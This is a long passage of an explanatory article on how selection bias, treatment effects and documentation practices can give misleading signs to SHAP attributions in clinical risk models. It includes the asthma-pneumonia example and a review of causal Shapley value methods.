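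Obesity did not look protective for every outcome. After full adjustment, patients with a BMI of 35 or more had 1.43 times the rate of hospital admission for heart failure. Readers might therefore draw opposite advice about weight from a SHAP plot for death and one for readmission.

Another check is to measure weight before the illness. People often lose weight because they are ill, which puts some of the sickest patients in the normal-weight group. *The obesity paradox and incident cardiovascular disease* compared people who already had cardiovascular disease with newly diagnosed people whose earlier weight was known. The paradox was strong in the existing cases but much weaker in the new ones, where the data no longer supported it despite larger samples. This suggests that weight loss and selective survival cause much of the paradox, but new cases are still a selected group.

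### How strong does the selection have to be?

Some researchers accept that selection can distort the association with obesity but doubt that it is strong enough to explain the paradox. *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* (Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues, 2016) models a population in which obesity and a hidden factor both cause a disease, and the hidden factor also causes death. It then examines only the people with the disease.

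When obesity had an odds ratio of 2.7 for death, selection made it look protective only if obesity's effect on the disease and the hidden factor's effects on the disease and on death all had odds ratios of about 20. Researchers would be unlikely to overlook a factor that powerful. Sperrin and colleagues also note that other studies found a similar protective association in the general population, where selection on disease cannot be the cause.

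This argument is weaker for small effects. If obesity had no effect on death and the three links each had an odds ratio of 2.7, the same model would give obesity an apparent odds ratio of about 0.95, which is a small bias but enough to turn a SHAP value negative. Sperrin and colleagues reply that an effect small enough to be reversed is unlikely to matter much. That is reasonable if the reader wants to estimate the size of an effect, but not if they look only at its sign.

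The distortion was far stronger in the hospital example, with an odds ratio of 0.25, because D directly determined who was admitted. In the obesity model, death comes after entry into the study and is connected to entry only through the hidden factor. Selection is therefore a greater concern when a model identifies a disease that brought patients to hospital than when it predicts what happens to them later.

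Stocks, Häggström and Fritz (2025), in *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*, reached a similar conclusion about prostate cancer, where the pattern is reversed. In Swedish data, each 5-point increase in BMI was associated with an 11% lower risk of being diagnosed with localized cancer but an 18% higher risk of dying from it once diagnosed. They simulated populations of 500,000 people, using realistic values for BMI and a wide range for the hidden factor. Selection generally changed the odds ratio for death by less than 4%, even when the hidden factor had extremely strong effects.

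An interaction between BMI and the hidden factor could make the bias much larger. In one hypothetical scenario, the hidden factor's odds ratio for diagnosis halved with each standard deviation of BMI, and the bias lowered the odds ratio between BMI and death from its true value of 1.12 to 0.89. Stocks and colleagues consider such a strong interaction implausible for prostate cancer, so they think the higher death rate is probably real.

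None of these simulations shows that body fat protects people with heart failure. They make it less likely that selection fully explains the results, but weight loss from illness, earlier diagnosis of obese patients and the flaws of BMI are still possible explanations.

Randomized trials of weight-loss drugs provide more direct evidence, because random assignment keeps treatment independent of hidden causes of death even in a selected group of patients. Garin and colleagues describe a trial of tirzepatide in 731 people who had obesity and the type of heart failure in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood. The treated group lost 11.6% more of their body weight than the control group, and fewer of them died of cardiovascular causes or had worsening heart failure. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong protective effect of obesity in such patients. But the drug may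 also help in ways unrelated to weight, and the trial did not test weight loss from diet or illness.

### COVID-19 samples

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most data came from people who had taken a test, been admitted to hospital or volunteered for a study. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, warned that such samples could create false risk factors and false protective ones. In their simplified UK example, only health workers and people with severe symptoms could get a test. The tested health workers included many mild cases, while everyone else in the data was seriously ill. Health work would therefore appear to protect against severe disease even if it made severe disease more likely.

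An analysis of UK Biobank examined how selective testing was. At the time, 1,410 of 486,967 participants had test data. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 were associated with having been tested, including frailty, medication, ancestry, air pollution and blood pressure. Selection alone could cause any of these to be associated with a positive result. Such associations are therefore open to doubt, but the analysis does not show how many are false.

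Estimates of the association between ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, and COVID-19 show how unstable results from such samples can be. Among users of a UK symptom-tracking app, people taking these drugs were twice as likely to report COVID-19 based on their symptoms. In an earlier, smaller version of the data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs appeared mildly protective, but there was no clear evidence of an association. The app's researchers found that non-random participation alone could explain the original result.

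Griffith and colleagues also considered a report that smokers seemed less likely to have COVID-19. They assumed that smoking had no effect and that 27% of the population smoked but only 5% of the sample did. They then varied how strongly infection affected entry into the sample. In 40% of the combinations they tried, selection alone at least doubled or halved smokers' apparent odds of infection. Some combinations are more realistic than others, so the 40% is not the probability that selection explains the report.

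*Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19* (Gao, Aveyard and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,869,534 adults from January to April 2020. All were registered with family doctors in England, as almost everyone there is, so the sample was not selected by hospital admission or testing. The hazard ratios below compare each group with people who had never smoked, after full adjustment.

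| | Hospital admission with COVID-19 | Intensive care with COVID-19 | Death from COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 cigarettes a day | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 10–19 a day | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 20 or more a day | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Former smokers | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Studying only hospital patients cannot explain the low ratios for current smokers, and adjusting for smoking-related diseases is not the main explanation. Before that adjustment, the ratio for hospital admission among people smoking fewer than 10 cigarettes a day was already 0.67. OpenSAFELY's fully adjusted ratio for current smokers was also below 1.

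Gao and colleagues think a protective effect is possible and support trials of nicotine. But their result, like OpenSAFELY's, could have other explanations, such as differences in exposure to the virus. If people quit smoking when they became ill, that would also make current smokers look healthier and former smokers look less healthy. The intensive care figures are uncertain because only 72 current smokers received intensive care.

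Even if smoking did protect people from COVID-19, it would not have been good for them overall. In the same study, current smokers had 1.42 times the death rate from all causes. A negative attribution in a model of COVID-19 deaths could therefore reflect a real reduction in those deaths and still not justify smoking.

### Correcting for selection

If researchers know each person's probability of entering the data, they can reverse the selection by weighting each patient by one divided by that probability. In the hospital example, the 400 admitted patients with both S and D each had a 0.8 probability of admission, so they count as 500 people. The 900 with S alone count as 4,500, the 400 with D alone as 500, and the 225 with neither as 4,500. These counts match the original population, so the odds ratio is again 1. In a model refitted with these weights, S would have a coefficient of zero and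 SHAP values of zero.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the probabilities, which they can do when the sample is part of a larger group with good records, such as the tested participants within UK Biobank. The estimate must include every relevant factor that affected entry into the sample, and everyone in the target population must have had some chance of entering. Griffith and colleagues explain that the UK Biobank data lacked important information, including symptoms and people's tendency to seek care. Nobody knew how many untested participants had been infected, so calculating the weights would also have required untestable assumptions.

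Researchers who have data only on admitted patients cannot estimate the probabilities of admission directly. They can compare the sample with population statistics or use outside data, as *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* does for a group of hospital patients with COVID-19. A sample that matches the population on average age or smoking rates may still be biased, because unrecorded factors or combinations of factors can affect who is admitted.

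Researchers can also use measures such as the E-value to calculate the smallest strength of selection that could fully explain an association. A large E-value makes selection a less plausible explanation only if no known effect on admission or testing is that strong. In the hospital example, having D raised the chance of admission sixteenfold among people without S, so an apparent odds ratio of 0.25 is unsurprising.

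## Treatment and documentation

Clinical data reflect what staff did and wrote down, as well as how ill patients were. If doctors treat one group of patients faster or more intensively, fewer of them die, and a risk model trained on those outcomes will predict a low risk for that group. If staff are more likely to write down a diagnosis when the patient survives, the diagnosis will be associated with survival. Either way, a harmful or harmless condition can get a negative attribution, even if the dataset includes every patient.

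### The asthma rule

The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes data on 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died in hospital. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients, using 46 predictors, and tested them on the other 4,352.

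One of the models was a set of if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tuned the rules to be cautious about calling anyone low risk. At one setting, the rules classified 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, a death rate of 1% that met the doctors' target.

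The rule-learning software also produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule does not appear in either paper from the 1990s. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, published it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper proposes that doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might discharge the patients who most needed treatment.

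Although the neural networks were the most accurate models, the team decided not to use them on patients and chose logistic regression instead. A network had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and it might have learned others that nobody could see. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative coefficient, but an analyst could change that by hand. This choice reduced accuracy only slightly on the 14,199 patients. Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other when the models picked out the 10% to 60% of patients most likely to survive.

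In 2015, Caruana and colleagues analysed the same patients using an additive model with ten pairwise interactions. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease to the list.

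None of this work used SHAP, but SHAP would have shown the same signs, because with marginal removal it recovers the curves of an additive model, apart from any interactions.

### How better care reverses a sign

Suppose that without intensive care, pneumonia kills 25% of patients with asthma and 15% of other patients. Intensive care cuts any patient's risk of death by 70%, and doctors give it to 90% of patients with asthma but 20% of the others.

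| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without intensive care | 25% | 15% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| Share who receive intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Observed death rate | 9.3% | 12.9% |

The observed death rate is 0.9 × 7.5% + 0.1 × 25% = 9.3% for patients with asthma and 0.2 × 4.5% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.9% for the others. Asthma adds 10 percentage points to an untreated patient's risk, yet patients with asthma die less often. If 10% of the patients have asthma and the model uses no other predictor, Kernel SHAP gives asthma an attribution of −3.3 points for each patient who has it.

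The sign depends on how doctors allocate beds. If they sent fewer than 69% of patients with asthma to intensive care and changed nothing else, asthma would become a positive predictor of death, even though the disease would be as dangerous as before. If they sent 50%, 16.3% of patients with asthma would die.

The model's predictions are accurate as long as care stays the same. Ordinary testing cannot reveal the problem because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. If the hospital relied on the predicted death rate of 9.3% and began giving intensive care to only 20% of patients with asthma, as it does for everyone else, the asthma patients' death rate would rise to 21.5%, more than twice the prediction.

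Caruana points out that the asthma pattern is useful for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care would predict them better by including it, but a doctor choosing between home and hospital needs to know the patient's risk at home, which is a different quantity.

### How much of the explanation did anyone test?

The treatment explanation is plausible but untested in the published work on these patients. Caruana recalls that the project's doctors suggested it when the team asked them about the rule at a meeting. They thought patients with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble sooner, sought help earlier, and went straight to hospital, possibly to intensive care. The 2015 paper omits the "probably" when it describes admission to intensive care. Neither account gives the number of patients with asthma who received intensive care, and none of the 46 predictors records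 treatment or the time from first symptoms to arrival.

The data also could not show how patients would fare at home, because every patient studied was in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma example shows how this assumption can fail. They add that a trial randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would show whether it holds, but would be unethical because some severely ill patients would have to stay at home.

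Later studies have found similar associations, but they do not establish the cause. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. A difference in who reached intensive care cannot directly explain this gap, but doctors may have admitted patients with asthma at an earlier or milder stage. The death rates are also unadjusted, and the stable asthma group had only 27 deaths.

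*Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, reports an odds ratio of 0.78 for death with asthma, and 0.73 among hospital patients. It also states that asthma "reduced the risk of death by 22%", which presents an association as an effect and an odds ratio as a risk ratio. The association came from patients aged 60 or over. Among younger patients, the odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.34.

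For chronic lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues write only that they "suspect" earlier and more aggressive care, and they call for further investigation. Chest pain may have a different explanation. The 2015 paper describes the predictor as a history of chest pain, but the 1997 list of predictors includes only pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself often causes. Patients too ill to describe their symptoms cannot report this pain, so a record of it may partly indicate that the patient was well enough to talk.

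The sign for chronic lung disease may also depend on how the researchers set up the data. One of the 46 predictors is a count of how many of ten diseases a patient has, and the ten include asthma and chronic lung disease. In an additive model, adding 0.1 to each of the ten disease terms and subtracting 0.1 per disease from the count's curve would leave every prediction unchanged, but a disease term of −0.05 would become +0.05. The sign of a single term therefore depends partly on how the algorithm divides the contribution between the individual diseases and the count. This cannot explain the original asthma rule, which used no other predictor, but it is a reason not to read much into a small negative term in the later model.

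### Editing the model

In his 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana says that removing variables such as asthma does not solve the problem and that they must stay in the model. If analysts delete asthma before training, related predictors such as wheezing can pick up part of the pattern, making it harder to find. Keeping asthma leaves most of the pattern in one visible term, which an expert can then set to zero or make positive.

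Anyone who edits a term must still choose its new value. In the worked example, setting the asthma term to zero would give patients with asthma a predicted risk of 12.9%, about half their untreated risk of 25%. Even if an expert knew the correct odds ratio for untreated patients, 1.89, and entered that instead, the prediction would rise only to 21.9%. It would still be too low because the rest of the model reflects risk under current care, and the 12.9% starting point includes the benefit of intensive care for a fifth of the other patients.

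Sometimes the data contain no information about untreated patients. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives aspirin every day to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If staff never miss a dose, no model can use that hospital's records to estimate these patients' risk without aspirin. He also says that every machine-learning model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. This is an impression from long experience, but his own pneumonia model provides several possible examples.

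### Diagnoses recorded more often in survivors

Documentation can reverse the sign of an attribution even if every patient receives the same care. Suppose that half of 10,000 hospital patients have hypertension and that it has no effect on their risk of death, which is 10% for everyone. Among the patients with hypertension, staff enter a code for it for 80% of those who survive but only 40% of those who die.

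| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with hypertension | 500 | 4,500 |
| Patients with a hypertension code | 200 | 3,600 |
| Patients without the code | 800 | 5,400 |

Of the patients with the code, 5.3% die, compared with 12.9% of those without it, which gives an odds ratio of (200 × 5,400)/(800 × 3,600) = 0.375. A logistic model with the code as its only predictor would have a coefficient of −0.98 and attributions of −0.61 for patients with the code and +0.37 for those without it. The mean absolute SHAP value would be 0.46, higher than for heart failure or male sex in the earlier example, even though hypertension has no effect on death in this one.

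This happens because staff coded hypertension in 80% of the survivors who had it but only 40% of the patients who died with it. If they had coded it in 60% of both groups, the records would still be incomplete, but the odds ratio would be 1. The difference in coding could hide even a large harm. If every patient who died had hypertension, compared with half of the survivors, the code would appear in 40% of both groups and the odds ratio would again be 1.

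Staff may record long-standing conditions less completely for patients who die than for those who survive. When a patient is dying, they may record shock, kidney failure and breathing failure but leave out a long-standing condition that had little to do with the death. They also have little time to ask about medical history if the patient dies within hours. In *COVID-19 hospitalizations in Brazil's Unified Health System (SUS)*, patients who stayed no more than a day had 3.58 times the odds of dying compared with a group that stayed longer.

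The same study reports substantial under-reporting of clinical conditions, yet states that hypertension and diabetes "had protective effects", with odds ratios of 0.85 and 0.75. Poor recording in patients who died could produce both ratios, but the study does not show whether it did. Obesity was associated with 56% higher odds of death in these data, so under-reporting does not bias the odds ratio for every diagnosis in the same direction. Staff may have been more likely to record obesity when it complicated a patient's care.

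*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compares codes with patients' charts to measure how completely the codes record risk factors in sepsis patients. Codes captured 96.2% of previous organ transplants but only 0.9% of peptic ulcers, and the median across risk factors was 53.2%. For one widely used disease score, the correlation between the code-based and chart-based versions was 0.59, and for another it was 0.42.

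These errors mattered less when the researchers compared hospitals. Errors in individual records can partly cancel in a hospital's average, but an attribution for one patient relies on that patient's own record. When the researchers identified sepsis cases from charts, death rates adjusted with coded risk factors had a correlation of 0.91 with rates adjusted using the charts. The correlation fell to 0.09 when they also used codes to identify the sepsis cases.

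### Scores that subtract points for disease

Models built from hospital codes often assign negative weights to diseases. The Elixhauser system, which researchers use to adjust for patients' other illnesses, consists of 30 conditions, each marked present or absent. *A modification of the Elixhauser comorbidity measures into a point system* (van Walraven et al., 2009) used records from the Ottawa Hospital in Canada to turn the system into a single score for the risk of death in hospital. The score uses 21 of the conditions, with weights from −7 to 12. *Comparing Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidity indices with different weightings* later derived new weights from Swiss hospital data, in which 13 of 29 conditions were associated with a lower risk of death.

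| Condition | Points, Ottawa | Points, Switzerland | Odds ratio for death, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | −4 | −6 | 0.59 |
| Drug abuse | −7 | −5 | 0.67 |
| Deficiency anaemia | −2 | −7 | 0.54 |
| Blood loss anaemia | −2 | −5 | 0.66 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Psychoses | 0 | −4 | 0.72 |

In the Ottawa score, a recorded diagnosis of obesity subtracts four points, while a fluid or electrolyte disorder adds five. If 5% of the background patients had an obesity code, Kernel SHAP would give the code an attribution of −3.8 points for a patient who has it.

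*New Morbidity and Comorbidity Scores based on the Structure of the ICD-10* says that a negative weight, such as the one for drug abuse, does not mean a disease prevents death, and calls such weights an artefact of the statistical method. The causal point is right, but "artefact" is too vague about where the weights come from. Patients with these codes did die less often after adjustment for their other codes, and the negative weights correctly reflect this. The report still needs to explain why the codes were associated with survival.

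The negative weights probably have several explanations. Staff may leave out depression or mild anaemia when a patient is dying of something else. People with a record of drug abuse may be younger than other patients, which matters if the score does not account for age. Adjustment may explain the weight for alcohol abuse. The Swiss model includes liver disease, which has an odds ratio of 3.83, so the ratio for alcohol excludes the harm that drinking does through the liver. The weights alone cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

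*Unpacking the Obesity Paradox in Lung Cancer* handles this ambiguity well. Among US hospital patients with lung cancer from 2020 to 2022, it found 33% lower odds of death for those with "an obesity code", which describes the record rather than the patient's body. Abnormal blood fats (dyslipidaemia), which had an odds ratio of 0.73, are another chronic condition that staff could easily omit from the record of someone close to death.

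Codes can also make a model look more accurate than it would be at the bedside. Iezzoni, Ash and Shwartz (1998) compared ways of predicting death after coronary bypass surgery. The AUC was 0.73 for MedisGroups, the system of clinical findings that also supplied the pneumonia data, while a code-based measure did better, with an interval of 0.81 to 0.86. They suggest that part of the advantage came from codes for life-threatening events late in the stay, possibly complications of the care itself. Hospitals usually assign codes after discharge, so a doctor admitting a patient does not have them, and a model that uses them may be predicting death partly from the events that led to it.

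### Tests that nobody ordered

A missing test result can also be informative, because doctors order tests when they are worried. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 patients look very ill, and that 20% of them die, compared with 2% of the others. Doctors measure lactate in 80% of the patients who look very ill and 10% of the others.

| | Lactate measured | Lactate not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who look very ill | 1,600 | 400 |
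| Other patients | 800 | 7,200 |
| Deaths | 336 | 224 |
| Death rate | 14.0% | 2.9% |

A model could predict death fairly well from whether lactate was measured, without seeing any of the results. If this were its only predictor, the attribution would be −2.7 percentage points for patients without a test and +8.4 for those with one. Skipping the test does not itself protect patients, but the decision to test reflects the doctors' judgement of how ill each patient looked, which other predictors may not capture.

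Cooper and colleagues explain that the pneumonia database recorded a zero both for a normal value and for a value that the medical record did not mention. Heart rate is recorded as zero for 91% of patients. In the 2015 model, a zero for urea lowers the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doctors do not order the test for patients who look healthy. That may be part of the reason, but a zero can also mean a normal result, and the data do not distinguish between the two.

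The same convention applied to diagnoses, so a zero for asthma meant either that the patient did not have it or that nobody mentioned it. If staff were less likely to ask about asthma when a patient arrived close to death, documentation could partly explain the asthma rule. Nobody has reported checking this for these patients either.

The timing of measurements can have a similar effect. The pneumonia models used the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, by which time treatment had begun. Staff are also more likely to catch an extreme value in a patient they check every hour than in an equally ill patient they check twice a day.

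Analysts often fill in a missing result with a normal or average value. In the lactate example, a patient with a measured normal lactate and one with no test could then have the same lactate input, and lactate's attribution would mix the result with the decision to test. A separate yes-or-no predictor for whether staff measured lactate makes the two easier to distinguish. With marginal removal, however, Kernel SHAP can combine "not measured" from one patient with a high lactate from another, creating another kind of impossible record.

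### When care or recording changes

Signals from treatment and documentation can predict well for years because hospital practices are stable. They fail when those practices change, even if patients and their diseases stay the same. If the hospital in the lactate example began testing everyone on arrival, 5.6% of tested patients would die, but the model would still predict that 14% would.

Coding can change just as abruptly. Suppose the hospital in the hypertension example started copying diagnoses automatically from patients' previous records, so that 95% of patients with hypertension had the code whether they lived or died. The model would predict a 5.3% risk for everyone with the code, about half the true 10%. Each patient's SHAP values would still add up to the prediction, so the doctor could not detect the error from the explanation.

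### Checking for these effects

One check is to add treatment to the model and see whether the attribution changes sign. In the asthma example, patients with asthma die more often both in intensive care (7.5% against 4.5%) and outside it (25% against 15%), so asthma would become a positive predictor of death. The check works so well here because asthma is the only factor that affects who gets intensive care. In practice, doctors also respond to signs of severity that may not be recorded, so intensive care could look harmful, and asthma could still look protective among the patients who received it. The extended model is also useful only for checking the original one, because a patient's later treatment is unknown at admission. Predicting risk under a chosen treatment also requires causal assumptions.

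Researchers can also redefine the outcome a model predicts so that successful treatment does not hide how ill a patient was. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, studied 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. They defined a dire outcome as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for breathing failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient with asthma who survived breathing failure because of intensive care would therefore still be counted as having a dire outcome.

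Restricting the reasons for admission is important. If the outcome in the worked example were death or any admission to intensive care, 92.5% of patients with asthma and 32% of the others would have it. Asthma would have a positive sign, but the model would mostly be predicting what doctors decide. The 2005 data, unlike the earlier data, included outpatients, but doctors had still chosen who went home.

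Comparing hospitals or periods is useful if care or recording differs between them. If asthma has a negative sign where most patients with asthma go to intensive care and a positive sign where few do, treatment is a likely reason. A sign that stays the same is weaker evidence against treatment or recording as the reason, because many practices are common across hospitals. Obesity has negative points in both Ottawa and Switzerland, possibly only because staff in both places tend to omit it from the records of dying patients.

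To account for documentation practices, analysts can add predictors for whether staff performed a test and when they ordered it. They can also take chronic diagnoses from earlier visits, which staff recorded before anyone knew how the current stay would end. More complete records can improve predictions too. *Modifying ICD-9-CM Coding of Secondary Diagnoses to Improve Risk-Adjustment* found that better coding of a few under-reported diagnoses, together with laboratory results, substantially improved predictions of death in hospital, while allowing more diagnoses per patient made little difference.

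The most direct check on a suspicious diagnosis is a chart audit. Reviewers read a sample of charts without knowing which codes each patient received, and decide who had the condition. In the hypertension example, they would find that the codes captured 40% of cases among patients who died and 80% among survivors. Dividing the coded cases by these shares gives 200/0.4 = 500 and 3,600/0.8 = 4,500, which recovers the true numbers of cases and an odds ratio of 1. This correction assumes that nobody received the code by mistake. The audit must also report the two groups separately, because the overall capture rate of 76% would not show the difference between them.

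## Shapley values that use causal knowledge

Kernel SHAP uses a model and background data, neither of which shows causal relationships. Several researchers have therefore added a causal diagram to the Shapley calculation. Some methods change the order in which predictors join a coalition, some change how the algorithm fills in removed predictors, and others explain the patient's outcome instead of the model's output. With a correct diagram, these methods can fix the signs of some misleading attributions, but each fails in some cases. How well they work depends largely on whether the predictors are causes or effects of the outcome.

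### Putting causes before effects

An ordinary Shapley value averages over every order in which the predictors can join. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead give each order π its own weight w(π), with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\pi)\bigr]$$

Here P_π is the set of predictors that join before i in order π, and v uses conditional removal. The analyst usually gives equal weight to every order that puts known causes before their effects, and no weight to the rest. A cause then gets credit for all the information its value gives about the prediction, including information that comes through its effects, while an effect gets credit only for what it adds once its causes are known.

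Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom but keep the other three. They also work with partial causal knowledge. In a model of US incomes, Frye and colleagues specified only that age, sex, race and native country causally precede the other eight predictors. The attribution to sex then rose from fairly small to the largest, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. They warn that incorrect causal information would cancel the benefits, so an expert should check it first.

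The earlier example of smoking and lung disease shows how this can change the sign of an attribution. Smokers had a 7.8% risk of death, compared with an average of 6.3%, but smoking lowered the prediction by 1 point when lung disease stayed fixed. If smoking causes lung disease, it must be added before lung disease, so its attribution for a smoker is +1.5 points instead of the −0.5 from Kernel SHAP.

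### Setting a value instead of observing it

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value of a coalition:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the known predictors to the patient's values, as in an experiment, instead of observing them. Setting a predictor changes its effects but not its causes. If smoking causes lung disease, making everyone smoke would raise the rate of lung disease, but giving everyone lung disease would not make more people smoke.

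In the example, setting smoking first adds 1.5 points to the average prediction, and setting it after lung disease subtracts 0.5. The causal Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.5 points. If smoking did not cause lung disease and a hidden common cause produced both, setting smoking would leave lung disease at its overall rate of 17.5%, so smoking would subtract 0.5 points in either order. The table gives smoking's attribution, in percentage points, for a smoker with healthy lungs.

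| Method | Smoking causes lung disease | A hidden common cause produces both |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Conditional removal | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Causal Shapley value | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Both columns use the same patient records and the same model, so any difference between the columns comes from the diagram. In the second column, if the common cause affects death only through lung disease, smoking does lower the risk by 1 point, and only marginal removal and the causal Shapley value have the right sign. The asymmetric value there equals the value from conditional removal because neither predictor causes the other, so there is no causal order to enforce.

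Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct part, which comes from changing the predictor itself, and an indirect part, which comes from the resulting changes in other predictors. In the first column, the smoker's +0.5 is the sum of a direct −0.5 and an indirect +1.0 through lung disease. A clinician who saw both parts would be less likely to call smoking protective.

They criticize asymmetric values for being sensitive to arrows with no causal effect. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets an attribution of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, while the causal values stay at 1/4.

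Causal Shapley values require at least a partial causal order. For predictors with no order between them, the analyst must also say whether their correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The algorithm then estimates how the removed predictors would respond, and the published implementation assumes a joint normal distribution to do this. An error in the causal order, the assumed source of correlation, or the estimated responses can change the attributions.

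### Explaining the outcome itself

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, use almost the same formula but replace the model's output with the real outcome, Y:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

These do-Shapley values divide up the average outcome that would result if someone set all the variables to the patient's values. An analyst can run a risk model on any artificial record, but can't observe how the same patient would have fared with a different smoking history. The coalition values therefore have to come from ordinary patient data and a causal diagram.

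This is possible only if the diagram and data determine the effect of setting the variables, a property called identifiability. Jung and colleagues require the outcome to come last in the causal order. They allow some hidden common causes, and prove that the effects are identifiable if no variable is linked to one of its own direct effects through a chain of hidden common causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also assumes a known diagram and identifiable effects. It further assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

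*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the method more practical. It proves that if the effect of setting each variable alone can be identified, so can all the do-Shapley values. It also shows that many coalitions can be redundant, so an exact calculation with ten variables needs between 10 and 1,024 distinct coalition values, depending on the diagram.

A negative do-Shapley value does not identify a protective factor, even when the causal diagram, data and calculation are all correct. Suppose that smoking causes lung disease as before, but only 15% of smokers have it instead of 30%. Smokers then have a 5.4% risk of death and non-smokers 4.8%, so smoking adds 0.6 points to the risk. Setting smoking first adds 0.3 points relative to the average risk of 5.1%, and setting it after lung disease subtracts 0.5. A smoker's do-Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.1 points,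 although smoking is harmful. The value is negative because half of its weight goes to the order that fixes lung disease first, and lung disease is one of the ways smoking causes death.

### Learning the diagram from data

Doctors often cannot draw a complete causal diagram. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn one from the data in *Causal SHAP*. Their algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes the connection between two variables if they are independent, either across all patients or among patients who match on other variables. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining connections as it can. A second algorithm uses regressions to estimate W_i, the total effect of predictor i on the outcome.

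Causal SHAP calculates a causal Shapley value for each predictor and multiplies it by

$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

It then multiplies all the results by a common factor so that they add up to the prediction minus the base value.

In a simulation, smoking and stress caused both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on the risk. The algorithm recovered these causal relationships and gave coffee an attribution of zero, compared with 1.95 from Kernel SHAP. The method can therefore remove a misleading predictor when the data meet its assumptions.

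The tests on real patients are much weaker evidence. Ng and colleagues added predictors to a model in order of importance and measured its accuracy at each step. The AUC for irritable bowel syndrome was 0.859 with Causal SHAP's order and 0.855 with Kernel SHAP's. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 0.627 and 0.626. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Ranking useful predictors first also improves the result, whether or not they are causes.

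The last step, which rescales the attributions, can reverse their signs. Suppose two predictors have causal Shapley values of +1 and −2 and weights γ of 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted values, +0.9 and −0.2, sum to +0.7, but the total has to be −1. The algorithm therefore multiplies both by −1.43, giving −1.29 and +0.29.

The method also assumes there are no hidden variables, which is rarely true of patient data. Even without hidden variables, several diagrams can fit the same data equally well, as in the earlier example of bookshelves, wealth and healthy gums.

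### Observing one predictor and setting the rest

In *cc-Shapley* (short for "causal context"), Martin and Haufe treat the predictor of interest differently from the others. They observe its value but set the values of the other predictors in the coalition, which they call the context:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i,\, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]\bigr)$$

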